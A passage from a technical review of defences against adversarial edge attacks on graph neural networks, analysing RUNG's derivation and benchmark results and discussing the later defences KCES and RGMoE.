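This matrix has a row and a column for every node, so inverting it is impractical on a large graph. Hou and colleagues keep only its diagonal, $2(q_i + \lambda)$. The inverse of a diagonal matrix is trivial, since each node's gradient is simply divided by that node's own number. The step $f_i - \nabla_i/2(q_i+\lambda)$ then simplifies to

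$$f_i^{(k+1)} = \frac{\lambda f_i^{(0)} + \sum_j \dfrac{w_{ij}^{(k)}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, f_j^{(k)}}{\lambda + \sum_j \dfrac{w_{ij}^{(k)}}{d_i}} .$$

This is one layer of RUNG, a weighted combination of the node's starting features and its neighbours' current features, and no step size remains. It also gives the exact minimum of $\hat{\mathcal H}$ for node $i$ if its neighbours' features stay fixed. The diagonal approximation does not account for the neighbours' features changing at the same time.

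If all of a node's edges have zero weight, the sums vanish and RUNG returns $f_i^{(0)}$, the MLP's output, as if the node had no links.

Yang and colleagues had already used this diagonal scaling in TWIRLS, but with an additional step size $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, their update has the same form as RUNG's except for the penalty and how it handles degrees.

The approximation is exact in a related model, *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which uses the MCP to make the attention layers of transformers more robust. Each output is estimated from inputs that stay fixed, so the matrix of second derivatives is already diagonal.

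### What the descent guarantee covers

Hou and colleagues prove that a RUNG layer never increases the objective:

$$\mathcal H\big(F^{(k+1)}\big) \le \mathcal H\big(F^{(k)}\big).$$

The proof has two parts. First, as in TWIRLS, $\hat{\mathcal H}$ plus a constant is an upper bound on $\mathcal H$, so a step that lowers $\hat{\mathcal H}$ also lowers $\mathcal H$. *Implicit vs Unfolded Graph Neural Networks* identifies this principle as majorisation-minimisation.

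Second, the diagonal step never increases $\hat{\mathcal H}$. A step that ignores part of the curvature could overshoot the minimum and end up higher on the other side. This cannot happen if the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(q) + W\odot\hat A + \lambda I$ has no negative eigenvalues. It has none, because for any features $F$ it corresponds to the expression

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E} w_{ij}\left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} + \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i\rVert^2,$$

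which is a sum of squares and can't be negative.

The theorem as printed mistakenly requires the weight $d\rho/d(y^2)$ to be non-decreasing in $y$. The proof needs it to be non-increasing, as a lemma in the paper's appendix correctly states. For example, the penalty $\rho(y) = y^4$ has weight $2y^2$, which increases with distance. At a current difference of 1, the proof's upper bound would be $2y^2 - 1$. This bound fails at a difference of 2, where it equals 7 but the true penalty is 16. The MCP's weight decreases with distance, so the proof covers RUNG even though the printed condition would exclude it.

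The main text also omits the factor of one half from the edge weight, while the appendix on hyperparameters includes it. Omitting it doubles every weight, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda = 1/9$, $\gamma = 3$, and all of a node's neighbours have the same degree as the node and are at a scaled difference of 1. The node's starting features then make up 25% of its new value with the appendix's formula and 14% with the main text's. Descent still holds, but for an objective with half the stated $\lambda$. Tuning $\lambda$ compensates for this, but anyone who copies the published value needs to know which formula the code uses. *ProTransformer* also omits the factor, harmlessly, because it divides the weights by their sum and has no $\lambda$.

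RUNG's weight, like the ℓ1 weight in TWIRLS, is infinite when two linked nodes have identical scaled features. Hou and colleagues avoid this for a node's link to itself by setting that weight to zero. For two different nodes, an implementation has to cap the weight or add a small constant to the difference, so in practice the guarantee applies to a slightly altered objective.

Descent does not guarantee that RUNG reaches the global minimum. The objective is not convex, so the features may settle in a local minimum, or they may still be changing after the last layer. A global minimum is not always necessary, since Varma and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error that hold at any point where the gradient is zero. However, these bounds assume Gaussian noise in the features and do not address false edges chosen by an attacker.

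Descent does not imply robustness either, because the objective that RUNG minimises on an attacked graph includes the false edges. The theorem also covers the ordinary squared penalty, which has a constant weight and gives a model no special protection. The case for RUNG's robustness therefore depends on the shape of the MCP and on experiments.

### Other penalties give familiar models

Replacing the MCP in the layer formula with other penalties leads to several earlier models:

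| Penalty $\rho(y)$ | Edge weight | Resulting layer |
|---|---|---|
| $y^2$, with $\lambda > 0$ | 1 | APPNP |
| $y^2$, with $\lambda = 0$ | 1 | Averaging step of a GCN |
| $y$ | $1/(2y)$ | ℓ1 smoothing |
| MCP | $\frac12\max(0,\ 1/y - 1/\gamma)$ | RUNG |

The first two matches, which Hou and colleagues describe as exact, hold only if we ignore each node's link to itself. RUNG leaves out these links, but the usual versions of APPNP and the GCN include them. A complete GCN layer also has trained weights and a nonlinear function.

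RUNG-ℓ1 is the pure ℓ1 model that Hou and colleagues compared with the Soft Median. It is useful for experiments because it differs from RUNG only in its penalty, so any difference in robustness must come from the penalty or its tuning.

As the threshold $\gamma$ grows, $1/\gamma$ goes to zero and RUNG becomes RUNG-ℓ1. As $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero, RUNG prunes all edges except those between nearly identical nodes, and the model approaches an MLP.

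### The running example

We again use five honest neighbours, at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. To show the effect of the MCP alone, we estimate their centre by minimising $\sum_j \rho_\gamma(|z - x_j|)$ with $\gamma = 3$. This omits RUNG's degree normalisation and its pull towards the node's own starting features.

With three false neighbours at 9, the minimum is at 1.0, the same estimate as without an attack, because the false neighbours are 8 away and have zero weight. If they are at 2.5 instead, they still have some weight and the estimate moves to 1.1. Each of them then pulls with a force of $1 - 1.4/3$, or 0.53, about half the force it would have under ℓ1.

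The next table compares the global minimum of the MCP objective with the median:

| False neighbours | Median, all at 9 | MCP, all at 9 | Median, all at 2.5 | MCP, all at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.10 | 9.0 | 1.85 | 2.5 |

When the false neighbours are at 9, the MCP estimate does not drift gradually as the median does. When they are at 2.5, it moves, but less than the median does with three or four false neighbours. Three false neighbours do the most damage between 1.2 and 1.4, where they are almost indistinguishable from honest neighbours and raise the estimate to 1.2, the top of the honest range.

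With five false neighbours at 9, the global minimum moves to 9. Each neighbour beyond the threshold adds a penalty of 1.5, so an estimate at 9 has a total penalty of 7.5 from the five honest neighbours. An estimate at 1.0 has the same 7.5 from the false neighbours, plus 0.58 because the honest values vary. The MCP does worse than the median here because it prunes the honest neighbours and puts the estimate exactly at the false value.

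An iterative algorithm may miss the global minimum, depending on where it starts. Suppose there are four false neighbours at 9 and the algorithm starts from the mean, 4.56. All nine neighbours are then more than 3 away, so they all have zero weight. The objective is flat there, so the estimate stays at 4.56, although the global minimum is at 1.0.

RUNG starts from the MLP's output rather than the mean of the neighbours, so an accurate MLP can protect a node even when most of its neighbours are false. If the output for the target node is 1, false neighbours at 9 have zero weight, and the plain estimate stays near 1.0 even if there are a hundred of them. However, an inaccurate MLP can cause RUNG to prune the wrong edges. If the output is 8, the honest neighbours have zero weight, and a single false neighbour at 9 draws the estimate to 9.

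### Choosing γ, λ and the number of layers

RUNG follows APPNP's design. An MLP containing all the trained weights runs first, followed by ten aggregation layers. Hou and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 for $\gamma$, and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for $\hat\lambda = 1/(1+\lambda)$. They chose the most robust combination that reduced accuracy on the clean graph by less than one percentage point.

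A small $\gamma$ prunes more edges, which improves robustness but can also remove useful edges. Hou and colleagues measured this trade-off on Cora with global evasion attacks computed against RUNG. At budgets of up to 10% of the edges, a small $\gamma$ tended to lose more accuracy than it saved, while a large $\gamma$ did at least as well as an ℓ1 model. At budgets of 20% to 40%, the best $\gamma$ was near 0.5. Their main Cora experiments used $\gamma = 3$ at every budget, because a defender usually doesn't know the attacker's budget. RUNG could therefore do better against large attacks than the reported results show.

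A threshold $\gamma$ that works on one graph may not suit another, because it applies to features that the MLP produces. If the MLP's outputs were ten times as large, the same $\gamma$ would prune many more edges. Training can therefore change how many edges RUNG prunes even when $\gamma$ is fixed.

The best $\hat\lambda$ was almost always near 0.9, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1/9$, whatever the attack budget. In APPNP, this value would give a node's starting features a constant 10% share in each layer. In RUNG, the share is larger for nodes that differ more from their neighbours. If the degrees are equal, $\gamma = 3$ and we keep the factor of one half, the share is about 2% when all the neighbours are at a difference of 0.1, 25% when they are at a difference of 1, and 100% when they are all beyond the threshold.

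Hou and colleagues see the stability of $\hat\lambda$ as a sign that the two parameters can be tuned separately. In RUNG the penalty becomes flat at $\gamma$, whereas in Zhang's original formula it becomes flat at $\gamma\lambda$, so changing $\lambda$ also moves the threshold.

Hou and colleagues also tested evasion budgets of 50% and 60%. With $\hat\lambda = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, RUNG still classified over 70% of the nodes correctly, more than the MLP. They describe these budgets as beyond the breakdown point and say that the node features supply the missing information. The running example supports the idea that a good starting point helps, but the budgets are less extreme than "beyond the breakdown point" suggests. Each budget is a percentage of the original number of edges, and almost all the changes are insertions, so after an attack with a 60% budget, false edges make up at most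 37.5% of the graph's edges, although they may be the majority at some nodes.

At these budgets, accuracy was also relatively high when $\hat\lambda$ was near 0.2, which corresponds to $\lambda = 4$. At this value, the model depends mainly on the MLP's output and much less on the edges.

Accuracy improved with more aggregation layers on both the clean and the attacked graph, but three to five layers were enough for reasonably good results. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the fast convergence of the diagonal step. When they plotted the objective layer by layer, it converged better with this step than with ordinary gradient descent using a chosen step size.

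### Cost per layer

In each layer, RUNG computes one difference for every edge, turns it into a weight and adds up the weighted features. For a graph with $n$ nodes, $m$ edges and $d$ features per node, $k$ layers take time proportional to $k(m+n)d$. The time for a GCN's aggregation grows in the same way, although RUNG does more work per edge. Pruning edges doesn't save time, because their weights have to be recomputed in the next layer.

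RUNG stores one extra weight per edge, which takes about as much memory as the list of edges. This is small enough for ogbn-arxiv, but Hou and colleagues still list efficiency as something to improve.

### Why the rule works less well inside a GCN

The same edge weights can be built into an ordinary GCN, whose layers then compute

$$F^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(\big(W^{(k)}\odot\hat A\big)F^{(k)}M^{(k)}\right),$$

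where $M^{(k)}$ is a matrix of trained weights and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. Hou and colleagues tested this variant with adaptive global evasion attacks on Cora ML. The table shows accuracy in per cent at different budgets, for the MCP and for an ℓ1 penalty:

| Model | Clean | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUNG | 84.6 | 78.9 | 71.8 | 65.1 |
| MCP weights in a GCN | 82.6 | 76.1 | 64.3 | 56.5 |
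| RUNG-ℓ1 | 85.8 | 78.4 | 68.1 | 59.8 |
| ℓ1 weights in a GCN | 84.0 | 74.7 | 62.7 | 53.5 |

At a 40% budget, the GCN variant reached 56.5% and RUNG reached 65.1%. The gap was larger on Citeseer, at 53.1% for the GCN variant and 65.3% for RUNG. The MCP's advantage over ℓ1 also shrank in a GCN, from 5.3 to 3.0 points on Cora ML at the same budget.

Hou and colleagues blame the trained transformation between one aggregation and the next. Suppose the target has the features (1, 1) and a false neighbour has (1, 9). If we ignore degrees, the difference is 8 and the first layer prunes the edge. If the trained matrix then keeps only the first feature, both nodes have the value 1, apart from what they received from other neighbours, so the second layer may give the edge a large weight. RUNG has no transformation between its aggregation layers, so large differences are more likely to persist. Hou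 and colleagues found that the correlation between edge differences in successive layers was about a quarter as high in a GCN as in an APPNP-style model. They also tried giving each GCN layer its own threshold, but this did not help much.

However, besides the transformation, the GCN formula also differs from RUNG in having no starting features and not dividing by the sum of the weights. If all of a node's edges are pruned, and its link to itself has zero weight as in RUNG, the GCN formula keeps nothing of the node's own features, whereas RUNG would return the MLP's output. A variant with trained transformations that kept the starting features and the division would show how much of the gap comes from each difference.

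The APPNP-style design isn't robust by itself. Under the same attack at a 40% budget on Cora ML, APPNP reached 49.0% and the GCN 48.4%, so the design helps mainly in combination with robust edge weights. Of the ℓ1 models, Hou and colleagues' GCN variant (56.5%) beat only the ℓ1 version of the GCN at this budget, although they write that it outperforms the best ℓ1 models. The Soft Median reached 58.1% and TWIRLS 58.7%. An MLP did better than all of these, at 65.0%.

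## What the RUNG experiments show

The evidence that RUNG stays accurate under attack is experimental, because the descent guarantee does not establish this. Most of Hou and colleagues' experiments were adaptive evasion attacks, which used PGD to search for harmful edges against each model separately. They fixed each model's hyperparameters before attacking it. They used the versions of Cora ML and Citeseer from Mujkanovic and colleagues' 2022 study and averaged each result over five random splits. The global budgets go up to 40% of the edges, about 2,000 on Cora ML, whereas the 2022 study stopped at 15%.

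Two experimental choices slightly favour RUNG. Hou and colleagues used only the PGD attack, while the 2022 protocol ran several attacks, including a brute-force search for local attacks, and kept the worst result. Hou and colleagues also chose RUNG's threshold and regularisation for robustness, but kept the original papers' values for the settings specific to each rival defence.

Some details of the set-up are unclear. The paper at one point gives the split as 80% for training and 10% for testing, the reverse of the 2022 study's, but the MLP's 65% accuracy on Cora ML looks more like the result of training on few labels. It mentions 20 target nodes per split for the local attacks, but the published percentages move in steps of two thirds of a point, which would fit 30 per split, or 150 in all.

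### Evasion attacks on single nodes

The table shows the percentage of target nodes on Cora ML that each model classified correctly under adaptive local evasion attacks. TWIRLS-T is TWIRLS with its truncated penalty, which gives distant neighbours no weight.

| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
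| Random-propagation GRAND | 84.0 | 47.3 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS | 83.3 | 71.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| TWIRLS-T | 82.0 | 70.7 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 40.7 |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

Random-propagation GRAND did only slightly better than the GCN, and at the largest budget neither classified any target correctly. HANG reached 5.6% accuracy at that budget. HANG's accuracy never fell below 64.5% in its own paper's white-box injection (evasion) tests on Cora, but those attacks spread 20 edges over the whole graph instead of concentrating on one node.

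The most informative comparison is between RUNG and RUNG-ℓ1, because they differ only in the penalty and its tuning. Their accuracies are 2.6 points apart at a 20% budget, or about four targets out of 150, and 55 points apart at 200%. Truncating the penalty in TWIRLS also helps, raising its accuracy at that budget from 12.0% to 40.7%. When there are many false edges, ignoring very different neighbours altogether therefore protects accuracy much more than limiting their pull.

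RUNG is ahead of the MLP at a 20% budget, level with it at 50% and behind it at 100% and 200%. The gap at 200% is only about five targets, well within the variation between splits. At that budget, false neighbours can outnumber genuine ones by two to one, so no average of the neighbours is reliable. The node's protection comes from the MLP output that RUNG starts from, which is why RUNG's accuracy levels off close to the MLP's.

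If every node came under such an attack, the MLP would be slightly more accurate than RUNG. But few attackers can attack every node, and RUNG is 11 points more accurate than the MLP on targets that nobody attacks. Suppose an attacker can hit a share $p$ of the nodes, each with a 200% budget, without affecting the others. RUNG's expected accuracy is then $84.0 - 14.7p$, which stays above the MLP's 72.6 until $p$ reaches about 78%. The GCN falls below the MLP once $p$ passes 12%. The Soft Median does so at 10%, because it starts from a lower accuracy on these targets.

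On Citeseer, RUNG's threshold has a visible cost at small budgets:

| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-propagation GRAND | 77.3 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Soft Median | 78.7 | 69.3 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 3.3 |
| TWIRLS-T | 76.0 | 70.7 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 47.3 |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 26.0 |
| RUNG | 77.3 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 61.3 |

RUNG-ℓ1 is four to five points ahead of RUNG at budgets of 20% and 50%, and the two are equal at 100%. RUNG is far ahead only when the attacker can add more edges than the target originally had.

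### Evasion attacks on the whole graph

In the global tests, the attacker tries to lower accuracy across all test nodes. The next table shows percentage accuracy under adaptive evasion attacks, with the attack budget given as a share of all edges.

| Model | Cora ML, clean | 10% | 20% | 40% | Citeseer, clean | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
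| GCN | 85.0 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 41.2 |
| GAT | 83.5 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 56.7 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| Random-propagation GRAND | 86.1 | 70.7 | 61.6 | 51.9 | 74.8 | 61.8 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 51.0 | 72.4 | 61.8 | 55.6 | 47.3 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 74.6 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 51.9 |
| TWIRLS-T | 82.8 | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.8 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 62.8 | 57.4 |
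| RUNG-ℓ1 | 85.8 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 59.8 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 53.9 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 65.3 |

On Cora ML, RUNG leads the Soft Median by only 0.3 points at a 5% budget and 0.2 at 10%, so a test limited to the smaller budgets of the 2022 study would have shown little difference between them. The lead grows to 2.3 points at 20% and 7.0 at 40%. At 40%, however, RUNG only matches the MLP, which uses just the papers' words, so the edges no longer improve the result.

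On Citeseer, RUNG leads every other GNN at 5% (71.4%, compared with 69.3% for RUNG-ℓ1), but it loses its advantage over the MLP sooner than on Cora ML. Its accuracy matches the MLP's at 20% and is 2.4 points lower at 40%. Edges also improve accuracy less on Citeseer before any attack. On the clean graph, the undefended GCN beats the MLP by 7 points, compared with 20 on Cora ML.

Of the models in the table, random-propagation GRAND has the highest clean accuracy on Cora ML, but it falls below the MLP at a 20% budget. At 40%, the undefended GAT is more accurate than GRAND, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, RGCN and Jaccard GCN. On Citeseer at the same budget, the GAT has no such advantage, so its Cora ML result is not evidence that attention is robust in general.

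The 2022 score, which measures the area between a model's accuracy curve and the MLP's until the two meet, allows a fairer comparison than any single budget. Joining the published accuracies with straight lines gives these areas, in percentage points of accuracy times percentage points of budget and without rescaling:

| Model | Cora ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 125 | 14 |
| Random-propagation GRAND | 141 | 15 |
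| Soft Median | 234 | 18 |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | 215 | 25 |
| RUNG | 295 | 50 |

By this measure, RUNG is about a quarter better than the Soft Median on Cora ML and nearly three times as good on Citeseer. But the Citeseer areas are small for every model because it is hard to outperform the MLP there.

### How hard the evasion attack tried

A gradient-based attacker gets almost no signal from an edge beyond RUNG's threshold, apart from a small effect through the node degrees. The weak signal is usually accurate, since adding the edge would do almost nothing. But the attacker may miss combinations in which some changes move the features closer together and so bring other edges within the threshold. Mujkanovic and colleagues modified GNNGuard to work around a similar problem, but Hou and colleagues describe no such step for RUNG.

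The local results on Cora ML leave this possibility open. RUNG's accuracy is 69.3% at budgets of both 150% and 200%, which could mean that the remaining targets are truly safe or that PGD got stuck. A brute-force search, which needs no gradients, could help settle the question. Graph rebuilding ruled out this search for the Soft Median with GDC in 2022, but RUNG doesn't rebuild the graph.

The transfer attacks provide some reassurance that PGD did not fail badly on RUNG. Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG with edges computed on each of the other models, and all of these attacks did less damage than the adaptive one. If PGD had failed badly, some of them would probably have done more. Edges computed on another RUNG model with different parameters were almost as harmful as the adaptive attack. An attacker who knows the design and has the data can therefore train a copy, so keeping the real parameters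 secret offers little protection.

The next table compares accuracy under transfer and adaptive global evasion attacks at a 40% budget. The transfer attacks probably used a GCN as the surrogate, since the GCN does almost as badly under them as under the adaptive attack.

| Model | Cora ML, transfer | Cora ML, adaptive | Citeseer, transfer | Citeseer, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 49.8% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 41.2% |
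| Random-propagation GRAND | 60.1% | 51.9% | 51.2% | 42.2% |
| GNNGuard | 69.9% | 51.0% | 64.2% | 47.3% |
| Soft Median | 60.4% | 58.1% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| TWIRLS | 72.8% | 58.7% | 66.4% | 51.8% |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | 67.1% | 59.8% | 58.7% | 53.9% |
| RUNG | 77.9% | 65.1% | 74.1% | 65.3% |

On Citeseer, the transfer attack lowered RUNG's accuracy by 0.2 points from its clean level, while the adaptive attack lowered it by nine. On Cora ML, GNNGuard beat the Soft Median by almost ten points under transfer but lost to it by seven under adaptive attack, so transfer results would again have ranked the defences wrongly. The Soft Median's Citeseer accuracies are the same in both tests at every budget. This looks like a copying error, so its transfer figure there is best ignored.

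Hou and colleagues also found that attacks on RUNG mostly added edges between nodes with similar features, because RUNG would have pruned the others. They then summed the squared distances between each node's aggregated features on the clean and attacked graphs. For ℓ1 models, this total grew with the attack budget, while for RUNG it stayed close to zero, which supports their account of accumulated bias.

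However, a sum of squared distances mainly reflects large movements. RUNG still lost 19.5 points of accuracy on Cora ML at a 40% budget, so small movements must have changed the predicted class of many nodes. This agrees with the running example, where three false neighbours at 9 had no effect on the MCP estimate but three at 2.5 moved it.

### Poisoning

Hou and colleagues compared only five models under poisoning, and random-propagation GRAND and HANG were not among them. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on the altered graph:

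| Model | Cora ML, 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | Citeseer, 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.9 | 69.7 | 60.7 | 48.7 | 65.5 | 59.8 | 51.0 | 37.9 |
| APPNP | 76.3 | 71.1 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 49.8 | 40.6 |
| Soft Median | 79.2 | 75.6 | 67.8 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 51.2 |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | 79.7 | 76.4 | 68.1 | 60.1 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 61.0 | 53.9 |
| RUNG | 78.5 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 71.3 | 69.7 |

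On Cora ML, RUNG is about one percentage point less accurate than RUNG-ℓ1 at budgets of 5% and 10%, but 4.5 points more accurate at 40%. At the 40% budget, RUNG is again level with the MLP, whose accuracy in the evasion tests was 65.0%. On Citeseer, RUNG's accuracy falls by less than three points as the budget rises from 5% to 40%, and it stays above the MLP's 67.7% throughout.

These results look strong, but they depend on how the attacker chose the edges, which the paper doesn't explain. The only attack it describes in detail keeps the model's parameters fixed. It reports no attack that, like Metattack and Meta-PGD, differentiates through training.

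The poisoned graphs appear to come from the evasion attacks, with the models retrained on them. At a 40% budget on Cora ML, four of the five models score within half a point of their evasion results, and RUNG-ℓ1's accuracies on Citeseer are identical in the two settings at 10%, 30% and 40%. An attack aimed at training would be unlikely to match the evasion results so closely. Reuse would also explain why RUNG does 4.4 points better on Citeseer under poisoning than under evasion at the 40% budget. If the attacker fitted the edges to one set of parameters, retraining would replace those parameters and could make some of the edges harmless.

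If that is how the graphs were made, the experiment shows that RUNG can learn from a graph with many misleading edges, but not that it can withstand an attack designed to spoil its training. Such an attack can do much more damage to a GCN. The GCN here still reached 48.7% accuracy with 40% of Cora ML's edges changed, while a GCN in the 2020 experiments of Geisler and colleagues reached 38.3% after Metattack changed 25%. However, the two tests used different graphs and numbers of labels.

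Poisoning tests are particularly important for RUNG because it depends on an accurate MLP output at large attack budgets. The MLP is trained through the aggregation layers, so false edges in the training graph can affect its weights. A poisoning attacker could exploit this to make RUNG prune genuine neighbours.

### A larger graph, injected nodes and adversarial training

On ogbn-arxiv, Hou and colleagues used PR-BCD for global evasion attacks. The accuracies in per cent were as follows:

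| Model | Clean | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.9 | 63.1 | 48.9 | 41.8 |
| APPNP | 71.7 | 64.2 | 50.1 | 42.2 |
| Soft Median | 71.2 | 65.1 | 54.1 | 50.1 |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | 71.6 | 65.5 | 55.0 | 49.6 |
| RUNG | 70.2 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 61.2 |

At a 1% budget, RUNG is no better than the Soft Median or RUNG-ℓ1, but at 10% it leads both by about 11 points. Its advantage appears at smaller budgets here than on Cora ML. Oddly, RUNG loses five points to the first 1% of edges and only 1.2 to the next 4%. On a graph this large, most of the random node pairs that PR-BCD examines probably lie beyond RUNG's threshold and give almost no gradient, so the search may have missed more damaging edges. The table has no MLP, so it is unclear how much of RUNG's 61.2% comes from the graph.

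Node injection was much more damaging. Hou and colleagues followed the set-up of *TDGIA*, an evasion attack, and allowed 100 new nodes on Citeseer with a degree budget of 200. RUNG's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 51.1%, but it still did better than RUNG-ℓ1 (39.2%), the Soft Median (38.9%), GNNGuard (34.7%) and the GCN (28.1%). However, an MLP ignores the graph, so nodes added after training cannot affect it, and the MLP in the edge tests classified 67.7% of Citeseer's nodes correctly. RUNG's accuracy under injection was about 17 points below that, its worst result relative to an MLP.

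One likely reason is that the attacker can give injected nodes features that fall inside RUNG's threshold. The paper doesn't specify whether the injection attack targeted each model or a surrogate. If it targeted a surrogate, an adaptive attack could lower RUNG's accuracy further.

Adversarial training on graphs with added false edges improved RUNG against global evasion attacks on Cora ML:

| Training | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
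|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| Adversarial | 84.3 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 72.8 | 69.1 |

Adversarial training improves RUNG by 5.5 points at a 20% budget and lowers it by only 0.3 on the clean graph. At 40%, it puts RUNG four points above the MLP, so the edges are still useful at that budget. The comparison includes no other model trained this way, so it can't show whether RUNG benefits more than a GCN would. It is also unclear whether Hou and colleagues recomputed the attack against the retrained model. If they reused the old edges, part of the gain may come from the mismatch between attack and model. Adversarial training needs a clean graph, so these results do not carry over to poisoning.

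All of these numbers come from the team that designed RUNG.

### KCES and RGMoE: later defences against poisoning

RUNG selects which edges to ignore based on the differences between node features in each layer. Two defences from 2025 look for other signs of an attack and focus on graphs that the attacker alters before training.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, remove suspicious edges before training begins. The method works with any GNN, so it could in principle clean a graph for RUNG. It first averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, as a GCN does, and scales the result to length 1. For nodes $i$ and $j$ with averaged features $\tilde x_i$ and $\tilde x_j$, it computes the similarity

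$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde x_i^\top \tilde x_j\left(\pi - \arccos(\tilde x_i^\top \tilde x_j)\right)}{2\pi},$$

and from all the similarities together a single number for the graph, its kernel complexity:

$$\text{GKC} = \frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes and $y$ holds provisional labels from a clustering algorithm, so the method needs no true labels. Complexity is low when similar nodes have the same label. For two nodes with a similarity of 0.3, the complexity is 2.5 if both labels are 1, and 10 if one is 1 and the other −1. A false edge between two classes makes nodes with different labels look alike after averaging, which tends to raise the complexity. For a simplified two-layer GNN, Jia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the test error that grows with the complexity.

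KCES scores each edge by the absolute change in complexity when the edge is removed, then deletes a chosen share of the edges, starting with the highest scores. Because the score ignores the sign of the change, an edge whose removal lowers the complexity from 4 to 3 gets the same score as one whose removal raises it from 4 to 5. KCES is equally likely to delete either edge, even though the first is harmful by the method's own standard and the second is useful.

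The bound that Jia and colleagues derive for the graph without the edge gets looser as the score rises, so the theory does not resolve this, and the case for deleting high-scoring edges is empirical. They find that attacks increase the number of such edges, and report that KCES beats the defences they compared it with and improves several of those defences when combined with them.

The KCES tests all use poisoning attacks, on five graphs that range from Cora to Flickr, an image-sharing network with more than 100,000 edges. The attacks are Metattack, Nettack, two other established methods and random changes. None was designed to get past KCES. An adaptive attacker could calculate the scores and choose edges that stay below the cut-off, much as attackers did with Jaccard GCN's filter. The attacker might also target the provisional labels, because the clustering uses the altered graph.

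*Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) proposes RGMoE, which relies on several models instead of one robust average. RGMoE trains a set of GNNs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each node. This single system is meant to resist edge changes, injected nodes and backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker attaches a small pattern of nodes to some training examples and labels those examples with a chosen class. The trained model then assigns that class to any node with the pattern attached.

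The idea came from an experiment with 48 ordinary experts on ogbn-arxiv. Under a backdoor attack, about 20% of the experts were robust, meaning the attack succeeded on them less than 20% of the time. But the router sent fewer than a fifth of the attacked nodes to these experts, so most of the attacked nodes didn't benefit from their robustness.

RGMoE changes how both the experts and the router are trained. It estimates how much each neighbour contributes to an expert's representation of a node, and penalises pairs of experts that rely on the same neighbours. If an attacker adds three false neighbours to a node, some experts should then still depend mainly on the genuine ones. The router learns to treat disagreement between experts as a sign of attack. For nodes where the experts disagree strongly, training reduces the router's confidence in the experts that agree with one another and encourages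 it to use the others.

This second step assumes that the experts that stand out are robust, as they were in the experiment, where most experts were vulnerable. If the diversity penalty makes most experts robust, the ones that stand out could instead be the few whose predictions the attack has corrupted. An attacker who knows the system could also look for edges that cause the same errors in nearly all the experts, which would leave little disagreement for the router to detect.

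## Conditions under which the defences fail, and what can be guaranteed

A defence that reweights edges needs a way to tell false neighbours from genuine ones. RUNG uses a neighbour's similarity to the node itself, and the Soft Median uses its similarity to the other neighbours. Random-propagation GRAND has no such test and assumes that neighbours can substitute for one another. The citation graphs used in most experiments suit all three defences because they have high homophily and informative features. Most tests also leave the features and labels intact.

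### Heterophily

In a graph with heterophily, a node's genuine neighbours mostly belong to other classes. Suppose the target node has the value 1 and its genuine neighbours are all around 9. With a threshold of 3 and equal degrees, RUNG gives every genuine edge zero weight and returns the output of its MLP, so the graph neither helps nor harms the prediction. The Soft Median compares the neighbours with one another, so its estimate is still about 9, which a classifier could learn to use. The Soft Median fails when the neighbours come from several classes and no class has a majority.

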